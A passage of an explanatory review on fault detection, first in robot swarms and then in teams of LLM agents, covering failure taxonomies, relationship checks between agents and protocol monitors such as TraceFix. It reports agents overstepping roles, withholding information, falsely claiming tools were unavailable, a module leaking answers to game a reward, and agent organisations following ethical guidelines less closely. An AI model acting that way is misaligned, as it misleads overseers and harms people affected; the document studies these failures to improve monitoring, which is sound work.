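Suppose both motors of robot 7 fail while the swarm is flocking. Because of sensor noise, one neighbour records it as moving, but seven record it as still, so the majority sets feature 3 to 0. Most other robots nearby have a 1 for that feature, which makes robot 7's pattern rare. One neighbour labels the pattern abnormal 70 times and normal 20 times, so it votes "abnormal".

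Another robot receives eight votes on robot 7, six for "abnormal" and two for "normal". It needs more than five votes to decide, so it lists robot 7 as abnormal and passes the list on. If it had received only five votes, it would have added nothing to its list, even if all five were for "abnormal". At the end of the tenth second, the robots clear their lists and start again.

### What the swarm detected

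Tarapore and colleagues gave one randomly chosen robot one of seven faults while the swarm performed one of five behaviours. In four of these behaviours, all the robots did the same thing (gathering, spreading out, flocking or heading for a landmark). In the fifth, foraging, the robots searched for a resource and carried it back to a nest. Each of the 35 combinations of fault and behaviour ran 20 times, for ten minutes each time. The table shows the average share of the time that the swarm identified the faulty robot.

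| Fault | Four uniform behaviours | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Front proximity sensors always report an obstacle or give random readings, or one or both motors fail | 89% | 84%, including the fault below |
| Front proximity sensors never report an obstacle | 55% | Included above |
| Range-and-bearing sensor misjudges where other robots are | 32% | 1% |

Results for the range-and-bearing fault varied widely. Under the uniform behaviours, the standard deviation was 41 percentage points, which is larger than the average. This suggests that the swarm identified the faulty robot almost all the time in some runs and almost never in others.

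Some misses occurred because the fault had no visible effect. Robots that are spreading out do not use the range-and-bearing sensor, and foraging robots do not use it while exploring or returning to the nest. A robot whose sensor is broken therefore behaves like a healthy one during these activities, and its relationships with the others are intact. A self-test might find the broken sensor before the robot needs it.

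In other cases, healthy robots masked a fault by compensating for it. A robot that cannot detect obstacles should bump into its neighbours, but in a gathering or a flock the neighbours moved out of its way. The swarm detected such a robot when it got stuck against a wall, away from the others.

Detection was also slow. In preliminary tests, the swarm took 51 seconds on average to identify a faulty robot. An e-puck moving at 5 cm per second covers more than two and a half metres in that time. When Tarapore and colleagues shifted each robot's clock by a random amount, five seconds on average, the delay rose to 127 seconds and the share of runs in which the swarm found the fault fell from 90% to 80%. They don't break the delays down by type of fault.

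They measured false alarms in separate runs with 20 healthy robots. The swarm correctly classified the robots as normal 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Even at these rates, many of a swarm's flags can be false, because healthy robots greatly outnumber faulty ones. Suppose a swarm has 19 healthy robots, each wrongly flagged 2% of the time, and one faulty robot, correctly flagged 89% of the time. At any moment, it will have an average of 0.38 false flags and 0.89 correct ones, so about 30% of its flags will be false. At the same 2% rate, a swarm of 1,000 healthy robots would have about 20 false flags at once.

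A longer tally would reduce false alarms but increase the delay. Tarapore and colleagues suggest a long tally if repairs are expensive and a faulty robot does little harm, and a short one if a fault could be catastrophic.

### Rare behaviour and shared faults

Since the classifier treats common behaviour as normal, it can flag a healthy robot for doing something unusual. In two of the flocking runs, between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they found the flock, which all the others had joined within 30 seconds. The swarm flagged the latecomers. Tarapore and colleagues argue that these robots were behaving abnormally, although nothing was broken. The alarm would be useful if it led to a lost robot being guided to the flock, but shutting the robot down would waste a working machine.

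The swarm usually classified robots as normal even when they were in rare roles. Foraging robots spent only 6% of their time signalling and 2% collecting the resource, and the swarm classified them as normal 98% of the time. If it had flagged them whenever they did either, that figure would have been at most 92%. The features may be too coarse to distinguish these roles from common ones. For example, a robot standing still to collect something can have the same pattern as one standing still at the nest.

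The method also raised few false alarms in a set of tests where all the robots switched to a new behaviour and later switched back. False alarms averaged no more than 1%, whether the robots switched all at once or one at a time, 12.5 or 25 seconds apart. The method could still make errors at the start of a change without raising this average much. When the robots switch 25 seconds apart, the first to change is alone in its new behaviour for that time. Flagging it throughout would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average for 20 robots over a 25-minute run.

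Removing the resource from the foraging arena had a more visible effect. The false-alarm rate rose to 3% for the next 140 seconds, while robots brought home what they had already collected. That rate is still low, but it shows that alarms are less reliable when a team is adapting to new circumstances.

Shared faults are a more serious problem. Tarapore and colleagues put a fault in only one robot at a time, so their results do not show what happens when many robots have the same fault. Suppose dust blocks the sensors of 12 robots out of 20 and makes them turn constantly. Constant turning is now the most common behavior, so the classifier may label the eight healthy robots abnormal. The same problem can arise when most of the LLM agents in a team share an error.

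A minority of faulty robots can make faulty behaviour look normal locally, because each robot sees only one metre around it. If five faulty robots get stuck in the same corner, each may see more faulty robots than healthy ones. A stopped robot that holds its neighbours in place could also make standing still look normal in its part of the arena. The high detection rate for motor failures suggests that a single stopped robot did not usually have this effect in the experiments.

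A model like SAFDetection compares the team with a standard learned from earlier runs, so it can detect a fault that affects every robot, provided the fault was not already there during training. But it is likely to raise a false alarm when the whole team correctly switches to a new behavior. The table compares both kinds of learning with a relationship that a designer has stated.

| Event | Stated relationship | Learned from earlier runs | Learned from current neighbours |
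|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that nobody foresaw | Alarm only if it breaks a stated rule | Alarm if it changes the readings enough | Alarm if it makes the robot look different |
| Correct but rare behaviour | No alarm if the rule allows it | False alarm if training did not include it | Possible false alarm |
| Whole team correctly changes behaviour | False alarm if the rule is out of date | Likely false alarm | Few false alarms |
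| All robots develop the same fault | Alarm if it breaks the rule | Alarm if it changes the readings enough | Probably no alarm |

With learning, the designer still chooses the six features, the 10-second window and the thresholds. The classifier cannot detect a fault that changes none of these features. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* that choosing the features takes some prior knowledge of the robots and their task. But the designer no longer has to specify which combinations of features are correct.

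### Checks that do not depend on the majority

One way to catch shared faults is to compare two descriptions of the same robot instead of comparing different robots. In simulations by O'Keeffe and colleagues, each robot works out its own features from its sensors and motor commands, while its neighbours work out the same features from what they see. If the two descriptions disagree in a large enough share of recent observations, the neighbours report a fault.

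If a robot's motors fail, its commands indicate that it is moving, but its neighbours see it standing still. This disagreement remains even if every motor in the swarm has failed, so the check does not need most of the robots to be working. It does need at least one robot that can still observe and communicate.

Having both descriptions also helps identify the fault. O'Keeffe and colleagues note that an outside observer may be unable to tell a robot whose motors have failed near a wall from one that has lost its sensors and driven into the wall, because both are motionless. But if other robots are nearby, the robot without sensors reports no neighbours, while the one with failed motors still detects them.

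Shefi and colleagues use a stated relationship, that every robot must keep up with the group. This is hard to check with a camera while the observing robot is moving, because its own motion also makes its neighbours appear to move. Each robot therefore alternates between moving and pausing, an idea taken from locusts. During a pause, any movement it sees comes from its neighbours, so it can measure their speed and later avoid those that are too slow.

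Pausing creates a new source of error because a paused healthy robot looks just like a broken one. If robots pause for a fifth of the time, a robot that checks a healthy neighbour once has a one-in-five chance of finding it motionless. Shefi and colleagues therefore keep the pauses short and add randomness to how robots treat neighbours they have classified as faulty, so that one mistake does not permanently exclude a healthy robot.

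They tested the method in a physics simulation and measured how closely the healthy robots' headings aligned, from 0 (complete disorder) to 1 (perfect alignment). They report that the swarm stayed ordered despite severe faults and that its resilience improved greatly.

Faults that come and go need a faster check. Suppose a robot in Tarapore and colleagues' swarm behaves abnormally for two seconds and then recovers. Even if a neighbour labels it abnormal for those full two seconds, only 20 of the neighbour's 90 labels are "abnormal", so the neighbour votes "normal".

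Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, address intermittent faults in formations where robots pass position data along a chain from a leader. Before any fault occurs, each follower sets up a backup path to the leader that avoids the robots on its usual path. It then compares the data from the two paths with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed difference is with a fault than without one.

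Suppose the two positions normally differ by random noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and a fault raises this to 20 cm. A difference of 10 cm is then about 34 times as probable with a fault as without one. A difference of 3 cm is about four times as probable without a fault as with one. A robot can therefore decide from a single comparison, without waiting for a tally. If it detects a fault, it uses the backup path until the fault disappears.

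Oğuz and colleagues tested the method in simulated formations of 20 robots with moving leaders. It detected intermittent faults with high accuracy and few false alarms, and the robots still reached their formations. The method assumes that the leader has no faults. If the leader sent a wrong position, both paths would deliver the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Other faults develop too slowly to cause a sudden difference. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) proposes servicing robots before gradual wear affects the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as responding after a fault had occurred. Gradual wear is also hard to detect by comparing neighbours, because robots of the same age may wear at the same rate. If every motor in a swarm loses 1% of its speed each week, no robot stands out, yet after half a year the whole swarm is more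 than 20% slower. Comparing each robot's speed with its speed when new would reveal the decline.

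## Which failures of LLM agent teams lie between the agents

A robot's neighbours can measure how fast it moves and where it is heading. LLM agents mostly exchange text, so their relationships are harder to state and check. An LLM agent is a language model with a written role and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software team of such agents. A project manager splits a customer's requirements into tickets and assigns them to coders. The coders edit a shared set of files, then ask another coder to approve the result. A monitor can run its checks on the team's trace, which is the log of all messages, tool calls and results.

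### How MAST counted failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a catalogue of failures called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six experts read 150 traces from five systems and grouped the failures they found, without starting from an existing list. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. By the end they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

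The published shares come from a much larger set of 1,642 traces from seven systems, which a language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled. Its decisions matched human labels 94% of the time, but most of those decisions marked a failure as absent. It found 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were also marked by humans. A few labelling mistakes could considerably change the share of a rare failure.

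MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues (44.2% of labels), inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) and task verification (23.5%). The shares add up to 100% even though one run can have several labels, so they are shares of labels, not runs. Older figures of 42%, 37% and 21%, from about 200 traces, still appear in some 2026 papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

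The shares also depend on the model. Agents ignored a teammate's input in 82 of 200 programming runs with CodeLlama, a small open model, and in 14 of 200 with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The definitions are still useful for working out what kind of check each failure needs.

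### Sorting the 14 modes

Cemri and colleagues grouped the failure modes by where the problem arises. The last column of the table instead groups them by what a check would have to read.

| Group | What goes wrong | Share | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Agent disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% | Per-agent, if the requirement is testable |
| System design | Agent oversteps its role | 1.5% | Relationship |
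| System design | Agent repeats a finished step | 15.7% | Per-agent |
| System design | Agent loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Per-agent |
| System design | Agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Relationship in some cases |
| Misalignment | Conversation restarts for no reason | 2.2% | Per-agent |
| Misalignment | Agent does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | Relationship in some cases |
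| Misalignment | Agent strays from the task | 7.4% | Neither |
| Misalignment | Agent withholds information | 0.85% | Relationship |
| Misalignment | Agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Relationship |
| Misalignment | Agent's actions do not match its reasoning | 13.2% | Per-agent |
| Verification | Work ends too early | 6.2% | Relationship in some cases |
| Verification | Verification is missing or incomplete | 8.2% | Relationship in some cases |
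| Verification | Verification gives the wrong result | 9.1% | Neither |

In the mixed cases, whether a failure lies between agents depends on the details. In one trace, an assistant kept reporting that a maths problem lacked necessary information, and its partner program kept replying with the same request to continue. This breaks a relationship that can be stated as a rule: nobody should repeat a request unchanged after hearing that it is impossible. An agent that keeps revising its own finished work gets the same MAST label but breaks no relationship with another agent.

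In another trace, a Spotify agent asked its supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor looked up the account passwords instead. A check could require the reply to match the type requested. But if the request is vague, the check may have nothing definite to compare the reply with. Similarly, a check can detect that nobody reviewed the final version of a program, but not that a reviewer only tested whether it compiled.

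Two failure modes escape both kinds of check. In an example of the first, an assistant correctly calculated that John had spent $4,500 at a market but answered $5,500, the amount he had left. A monitor would have to understand the question to notice the mistake. In the second, verification gives the wrong result, so the author and the reviewer agree on a faulty product, much like the helicopters that all missed the way-point. Only a test against something outside the team, such as the rules of chess for a chess program, would expose the error.

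*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs with three newer models and found that wrong verification separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

### Four modes as checks on a trace

Suppose each event in a trace records the time, the agent, its action, the recipient and the content. Four of the modes then become the following checks:

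1. **Overstepped role.** In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Whenever an agent ends a discussion, the check looks for an earlier message in which the chief executive agreed to end it. If there is none, it raises an alarm.
2. **Withheld information.** A phone agent knew what format a username needed but did not tell its supervisor, whose logins kept failing. The check raises an alarm if agent A has read a requirement, agent B sends a value that violates it, and B tries again before A has passed the requirement on.
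3. **Ignored input.** A painter needs seven hours per room and has painted five of 12 rooms. One agent calculated that 14 hours of work remained, and another gave the correct answer, 49. The first agent endorsed the second's conclusion but still submitted 14. The check raises an alarm if two agents give different answers and the team submits one before either agent has changed its answer or a third has decided between them.
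4. **Repeated step.** The check raises an alarm if one agent runs the same command on the same input three times.

The first three checks compare events from at least two agents, while the fourth needs only one agent's log. But the fourth must count the contents of shared files as part of the input, or it will raise a false alarm when a coder reruns a test because another agent has edited the program.

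Some cases of an agent overstepping its role can be detected without a relationship check. If a reviewer may never edit files, for example, a monitor can check this from the reviewer's actions alone. The chief product officer's case does need a relationship check, because the officer is allowed to end the discussion once the chief executive has agreed.

Two recent systems use similar checks. *Maat* (2026) tests hand-offs for missing fields, names and values that change between agents, and breaches of role boundaries. It maps these tests to MAST modes but describes the mapping as conceptual, with limited evidence so far for the role checks. *ATC* (2026) tests each output before teammates see it. It looks for behaviour outside the agent's role, work that belongs to another role, kinds of statement the role may not make, and breaches of the role's logical rules. Much of this is per-agent checking,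 because it compares a single output with a fixed description.

### Why the misalignment share is the wrong number

The 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment is larger than the share of failures that relationship checks would catch. The largest mode in that group, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions. Only withheld information and ignored input always involve a relationship between agents, and together they account for less than 3% of all labels. Including every failure to ask for clarification raises this to 9.6%, or about 30% of the misalignment group.

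The other two groups also contain relationship failures. Overstepped roles, failures to stop, early endings and missing reviews make up 28.3% of all labels, though only some of these cases break a relationship. Overall, relationship checks might catch between 4% and 38% of the labelled failures. The labels can't narrow this range because they don't record whose states were in conflict. Frequency is also a poor measure of harm. Cemri and colleagues found that withheld information was rare but occurred almost exclusively in failed runs.

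In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined the misalignment labels by trying to turn labelled failures into questions about what a teammate knew and what the agent should therefore have done. Of 423 traces with a misalignment label, 258 came from maths runs in which an assistant worked with a program that only executed its code, so it had no teammate whose knowledge it could misjudge. In a separate pass over 242 traces from other systems, they got a clear question and answer from only 39.

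The study's criteria were narrower than those of relationship checks, so that 16% does not measure what the checks would catch. For example, two agents can edit the same file at once without either misjudging what the other knows. But the study does show that the label covers many failures in which no agent misread another.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs to their origins and judge which safeguards could have addressed them. The model judged that coordination protocols could have addressed the errors in 18 runs (19%), and that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had not used could have done so in 70 (74%). Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, and no human checked a sample of the model's labels.

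The same study found that 68 of the 95 runs contained evidence against the error before they failed, but that agents acted on it in only seven. Some of this evidence was in messages between agents. A relationship check that compared one agent's belief with another's report might therefore catch more than the 19% suggests.

### When "the same plan" is a matter of degree

The simulated pilots chose from a fixed list of plans, so any two pilots either had the same plan or did not. LLM agents often describe their plans in prose, and each may restate the plan slightly differently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a message in a conventional distributed system is either right or wrong, whereas the meaning of messages between LLM agents can change gradually without an obvious error at any step.

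A check that compares only neighbouring agents can miss gradual change. Suppose each of five hand-offs preserves 95% of the meaning of the previous message, and the check requires at least 90%. Every hand-off passes, but the final message preserves only about 77% of the original. Small errors can build up in the same way when robots measure their positions from their neighbours. Comparing every message with the original would detect this drift, but it would also raise an alarm when the team has deliberately changed its plan.

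Some parts of a message disappear much faster than others when agents pass it on. *EAIR* (2026) tested simulated company workflows in which information passed through several agents before reaching a customer. At the first hand-off, 137 of 146 summaries (94%) left out the manager's uncertainty. The scope of the statement changed in no more than 3.3% of summaries at any hand-off. In one run, the final email referred to an approval that did not exist.

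Making the agents ask the approver helped only partly. They consulted the approver in 29 of 30 runs, but seven emails still went out with a changed meaning, because the agents did not always use the reply to correct documents they had already written. At least six of those seven runs would have passed a check that tested only whether someone had asked the approver.

A constraint can also lose its effect while remaining in the text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a summary that must go to an outside vendor before a deadline. Sharing it requires a security review, and the approval is missing. The next agent may still have this information but no longer treat it as a reason to stop. A check that searches for the words "security review" would find them and pass the hand-off. A better check would apply to the action itself, blocking the email until the approval is on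 record.

Comparing structured fields has limits too. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured how far one agent's opinion shifted the opinions of agents further down a chain. The shift was 78% smaller than with full messages when agents forwarded only numbers for their opinion and confidence, and 31% smaller when they forwarded only their written reasons. A monitor that read only the numbers would therefore miss much of the influence. Agents also partly countered the drift. When an agent received an opinion different from its own independent judgement, it moved back towards that judgement by 24% of the distance on average.

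### Errors that agents share

Many teams run every agent on the same model and change only the role description. The agents may then make the same mistake and agree on it. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents from the same model family often succeeded and failed together on several benchmarks, in line with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The correlation was often stronger when agents passed answers along a chain or debated than when they answered separately.

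This complicates a rule that makes agents talk until they agree. Discussion may correct an error, but it can also spread one, and once the agents agree, a monitor can no longer use their disagreement to detect the error.

Some teams use different models instead. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4o models determine the outcomes of prediction markets. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean no association. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. On a question with only two possible answers, two wrong models must agree, so comparing this pair would reveal at most 23% of DeepSeek's errors. The shared errors typically arose because the evidence the models retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Giving each agent a different source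 might therefore help more than giving each a different model.

Adding agents and taking a vote does not remove an error the agents share, just as a fourth helicopter would not have corrected wrong mission orders. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how agents with the same wrong answer can outvote a minority that has the right one.

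### Written roles do not settle it

Cemri and colleagues tried to stop agents in ChatDev from overstepping their roles by describing the roles more clearly. They rewrote the prompts to let only superior agents end conversations and to tell the tester to look for unusual cases. ChatDev's success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, a gain of three tasks. Another change, which kept the work going until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, raised the rate to 40.6%, leaving 19 tasks unsolved.

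Problems of this kind persist in newer models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Every agent had a written brief, private documents and its own tools, and acted for a different person or organisation. Lead agents routinely submitted their work before teammates had replied, and did so more often as teams grew. Some reported that a document was "not provided" when a teammate they had never contacted had it.

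A monitor could check for both failures using the trace and the list of who holds which documents. Some agents checked a relationship themselves by comparing their copies of a contract line by line before filing them.

But Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked a teammate's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The whole team may accept a false report like this and stop trying. The agents then all hold the same false belief, so checking whether they agree doesn't reveal the error.

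Agents can also drift from their roles over a long conversation. *Drift No More* (2026) describes a run in which three failures coincided at turn 47. The agent managing the team's memory began answering users directly, the planner used a budget that had been replaced 12 turns earlier, and the coordinator still pursued the old goal. These failures break three of the relationships defined for robots and pilots: keeping to a role, using the latest result and following the same plan.

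In the pilot study of 200 conversations, 87% of failures came within two turns of a drop in a score computed from the models' internal states. That figure is little help in estimating false alarms, because it doesn't count drops that occurred without a failure. The AI judges that labelled the failures disagreed mainly over cases in which an agent did something useful that was not its job. A stricter rule about roles would flag those cases, but it might also prevent some helpful work.

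Training can also push agents out of their roles. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) trained two pipelines with rewards that depended only on the final answer. In one, a module that was supposed to break a question into smaller ones increasingly put the answer in those smaller questions. Accuracy rose steadily, so a test of the final answers would have shown only improvement. Adding a training signal for role-keeping stopped the drift but lowered accuracy somewhat.

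### Organisations that behave worse than single agents

Shen and colleagues asked whether a team of agents follows ethical guidelines as well as a single agent running the same model. They gave both 12 tasks in which unethical choices could improve business results. Ten were consulting jobs based on US enforcement cases. One of these was to raise the profits of a regional bank, and in the real case the company had turned to discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects, one for a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation and one for a hospital system that could cut costs by missing cases of sepsis.

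Each consulting task was run 15 times and each software task 50 times. With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations on average achieved better business results than single agents but followed the guidelines less closely. Human raters scored 74 consulting proposals without knowing which came from organisations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethics score was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations.

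Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap, which fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale when refusals were left out. Shen and colleagues also tested 90 organisations of different sizes and structures, and the gap did not depend strongly on how the agents were organised.

The gap depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no similar gap, although GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in organisations. A team is therefore not always less ethical than its members, but an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

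The transcripts point to failures between agents. In some consulting runs, agents raised ethical concerns by email, and their colleagues ignored them and left them out of later emails. A rule requiring an answer to every objection before a proposal goes out would have caught this. In one news run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent that approved it had written a more balanced algorithm but did not mention the conflict. Comparing that algorithm with the proposed strategy could have revealed the conflict.

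Other failures arose when the manager divided up the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider ethics, while single agents saw the whole problem. If the original brief states a constraint, a monitor can check that every relevant ticket repeats it. In the consulting tasks, many of the constraints the organisations overlooked came from the model's general guidelines, not the client's request, so someone would have to add them to the brief before a monitor could check for them.

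## LLM agents that share locks and message channels

Some relationships between LLM agents are easy to state exactly, such as which agent holds a lock. A lock is a record that lets one agent at a time use a resource, like a file or a laboratory instrument, while others wait. A monitor can look up who holds the lock, whereas a helicopter pilot had to infer from behaviour whether a teammate was shooting.

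LLM agents often misuse locks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Agents claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock was supposed to stop two of them from taking the same task. Some agents never released the lock, some failed while holding it, and others edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not help.

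*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that searches the team's protocol for failures before the run, and a monitor that blocks any lock or message operation the protocol does not allow.

### From a task description to a protocol

The process starts with a plain-language task description, which gives the participants, the resources and who can send messages to whom. It does not explain how to avoid conflicts. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, turns the description into a "topology", which lists three things:

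- **Agents**, such as a chemist and a biologist.
- **Resources**, which are locks or counters. A counter tracks a limited supply, such as eight biological samples.
- **Channels**, which are one-way message queues, each with a list of permitted labels.

In a drug discovery task, for example, the topology has seven agents, four locks, one counter and 12 channels. The formulation scientist can send the biologist only messages labelled "formulated" or "done".

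The model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language for describing programs that run side by side. The steps include sending and receiving messages and taking and releasing locks. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the protocol includes both options. A translator converts the result into TLA+, a formal language that describes a system as states and the transitions between them. Finally, a model checker called TLC explores every state the protocol can reach within set limits. It searches for four failures:

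1. A deadlock, in which no agent can take another step.
2. Two agents holding the same lock.
3. A lock that remains unreleased when the agents finish.
4. A message that remains unread when the agents finish.

A check on one agent could find the third failure, because an agent's own log shows whether it released its locks. The other three depend on what several agents have done.

In one flawed protocol, a developer agent takes the lock on the code repository and then the lock on the build server, while a testing agent takes them in the opposite order. Each agent goes through four stages: no locks, first lock, both locks, finished. Of the 16 combinations of stages, three are impossible because both agents would hold the same lock. TLC can reach the other 13, and one of them is a deadlock, in which each agent holds its first lock and waits for the other's. An ordinary test reveals the deadlock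 only if both agents take their first lock before either takes its second.

Holding one lock while waiting for another is normal, so a check that looks at only one agent can't identify the deadlock without also raising false alarms. A time limit on waiting would eventually catch it, but would also be triggered when a teammate was just slow. In the repaired protocol, the developer uses only the repository lock and the test agent uses only the build server lock.

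### One message too many

Another common flaw involves an agent that stops too early. In the same task, a reviewer serves three developers, and the first protocol told it to stop after three approvals. That can fail as follows:

1. Developers A, B and C each request a review. The reviewer approves all three requests and stops.
2. Developer B tries to build the program, but the build tool fails.
3. B changes the code and sends a fourth request.
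4. Nobody reads the request, so B waits indefinitely, as does any agent that needs B's work.

Both agents followed their instructions. The protocol works whenever the build succeeds, so a designer could test it many times without noticing the problem. TLC finds it because the protocol includes the case where B has to return for another review.

In the repaired protocol, each developer sends a "review_done" message when it needs no more reviews, and the reviewer stops once it has received this message from all three. If the reviewer instead stopped after four approvals, the same problem would occur at the fifth request.

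The same flaw can block a larger team. In a survey-writing task, a data analyst stopped after answering each of four researchers once. The reviewer then asked one researcher for a revision that required new figures. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC returned the 97 steps that led to this deadlock, and the language model used them to repair the protocol. After a second repair fixed a similar flaw in the reviewer's steps, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a failure.

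### How far the search can be trusted

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks: 16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. The first protocol passed in 30 tasks, and the other 18 needed between one and four repairs. Only four of the 16 hard tasks passed on the first attempt. Of the 29 failed attempts, 20 had deadlocks. Six of these came from agents that stopped too early, and seven from agents that committed to listening on one channel before they knew which channel would carry a message.

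All nine tasks with locks but no channels passed on the first attempt. The model had the agents take locks in alphabetical order, a well-known way to prevent circular waiting. If every agent takes lock A before lock B, no agent can hold B while waiting for A. Messages combined with retries and revisions caused the difficulties.

TLC reports a violation if more than a set number of messages, normally three, are waiting in one channel. Xia and colleagues tested whether this limit hid failures by raising it to five and then seven on five hard tasks. Four tasks passed at every setting, but this adds little evidence because a protocol that passes with a limit of three never has more than three messages waiting, so raising the limit can't reveal new states. The check on the fifth task ran out of time at all three settings, so the task's earlier pass presumably relied on a lower limit or a simplified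 protocol.

Simplification is a more serious concern. Five of the 29 failed attempts ran out of time, and some repairs simplified the retries to make the search manageable. But the retries produce the extra message. If the protocol leaves out the failed build, a reviewer that stops after three approvals passes all four tests. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) makes the more general point that a specification can have correct syntax and still describe the wrong behaviour.

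Xia and colleagues also chose not to check whether the agents ever finish, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft. Their check can therefore miss a livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool that examines workflows before they run, found a simple case in which agents took turns brainstorming and had no path to the end of the workflow.

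### What the monitor checks

Each agent's prompt contains its steps from the checked protocol. During the run, the monitor compares every lock and message operation with the topology. In the survey task, for example, researcher A can send messages only to the data analyst and the reviewer, and can take only the locks for section A and the database. The monitor rejects anything else. An agent that requests a permitted lock held by a teammate has to wait.

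Suppose the formulation scientist labels a message "ready" instead of "formulated". Without a monitor, the biologist might keep waiting for "formulated". The monitor rejects the message, so the scientist can correct the label.

The monitor does not check the order of steps. The scientist could send "formulated" before formulating anything, or a developer could take two permitted locks in the wrong order and cause a deadlock. The monitor also does not check the quality of the work, so a reviewer can approve a program that does not run.

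Much of this checking looks at one agent at a time. The monitor uses a fixed list to check whether researcher A may send a certain label to the reviewer, and does not need to know what the reviewer is doing. Only the lock checks depend on the current state of other agents. TLC searches for deadlocks before the run, but the monitor does not look for them during it.

Xia and colleagues suggest recording each agent's current step, which would let the monitor reject operations that come out of order. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a way to guarantee the order by construction.

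### Four ways to run the same tasks

To find out whether the protocols help during a run, Xia and colleagues compared four runtimes, the systems that carry out the agents' operations:

- **Monitored:** agents have the checked protocol in their prompts, and the monitor enforces the topology.
- **Prompts only:** agents have the same tools and protocol-based prompts, but the system checks only that each tool exists.
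- **Fully enforced:** a mediator program handles every lock and message for the agents, so they cannot depart from the protocol.
- **Chat only:** agents coordinate in a shared chat room, with no locks, channels or protocol.

They ran all 48 tasks in each of the four runtimes with two models, GPT-5-mini and the weaker GPT-5-nano. They ran each combination three times at each fault level, with zero, one or two added tool failures. That makes 48 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 runs, or 432 for each pairing of runtime and model. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini.

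| Runtime | Runs that met all objectives | Average share of objectives met | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% | 93 s |
| Prompts only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% | 136 s |
| Fully enforced | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 125 s |
| Chat only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% | 229 s |

In the table, full enforcement led to about half as many deadlocks and livelocks as monitored execution. This contradicts the statement by Xia and colleagues on their project page that monitored execution matches or beats the alternatives on every metric.

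In the chat-only runs, 61% of tool calls tried to use a resource that another agent was using. The agents broke the lock rules 879 times in these runs, compared with eight times in the prompts-only runs and never in the other two runtimes. A prompt containing a good protocol therefore prevented nearly all the lock violations, even without the monitor.

With GPT-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and fully enforced runtimes, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. The monitor rejected 2,350 operations, up from 1,354. Weaker models broke the protocol more often, so they benefited more from a system that blocked violations.

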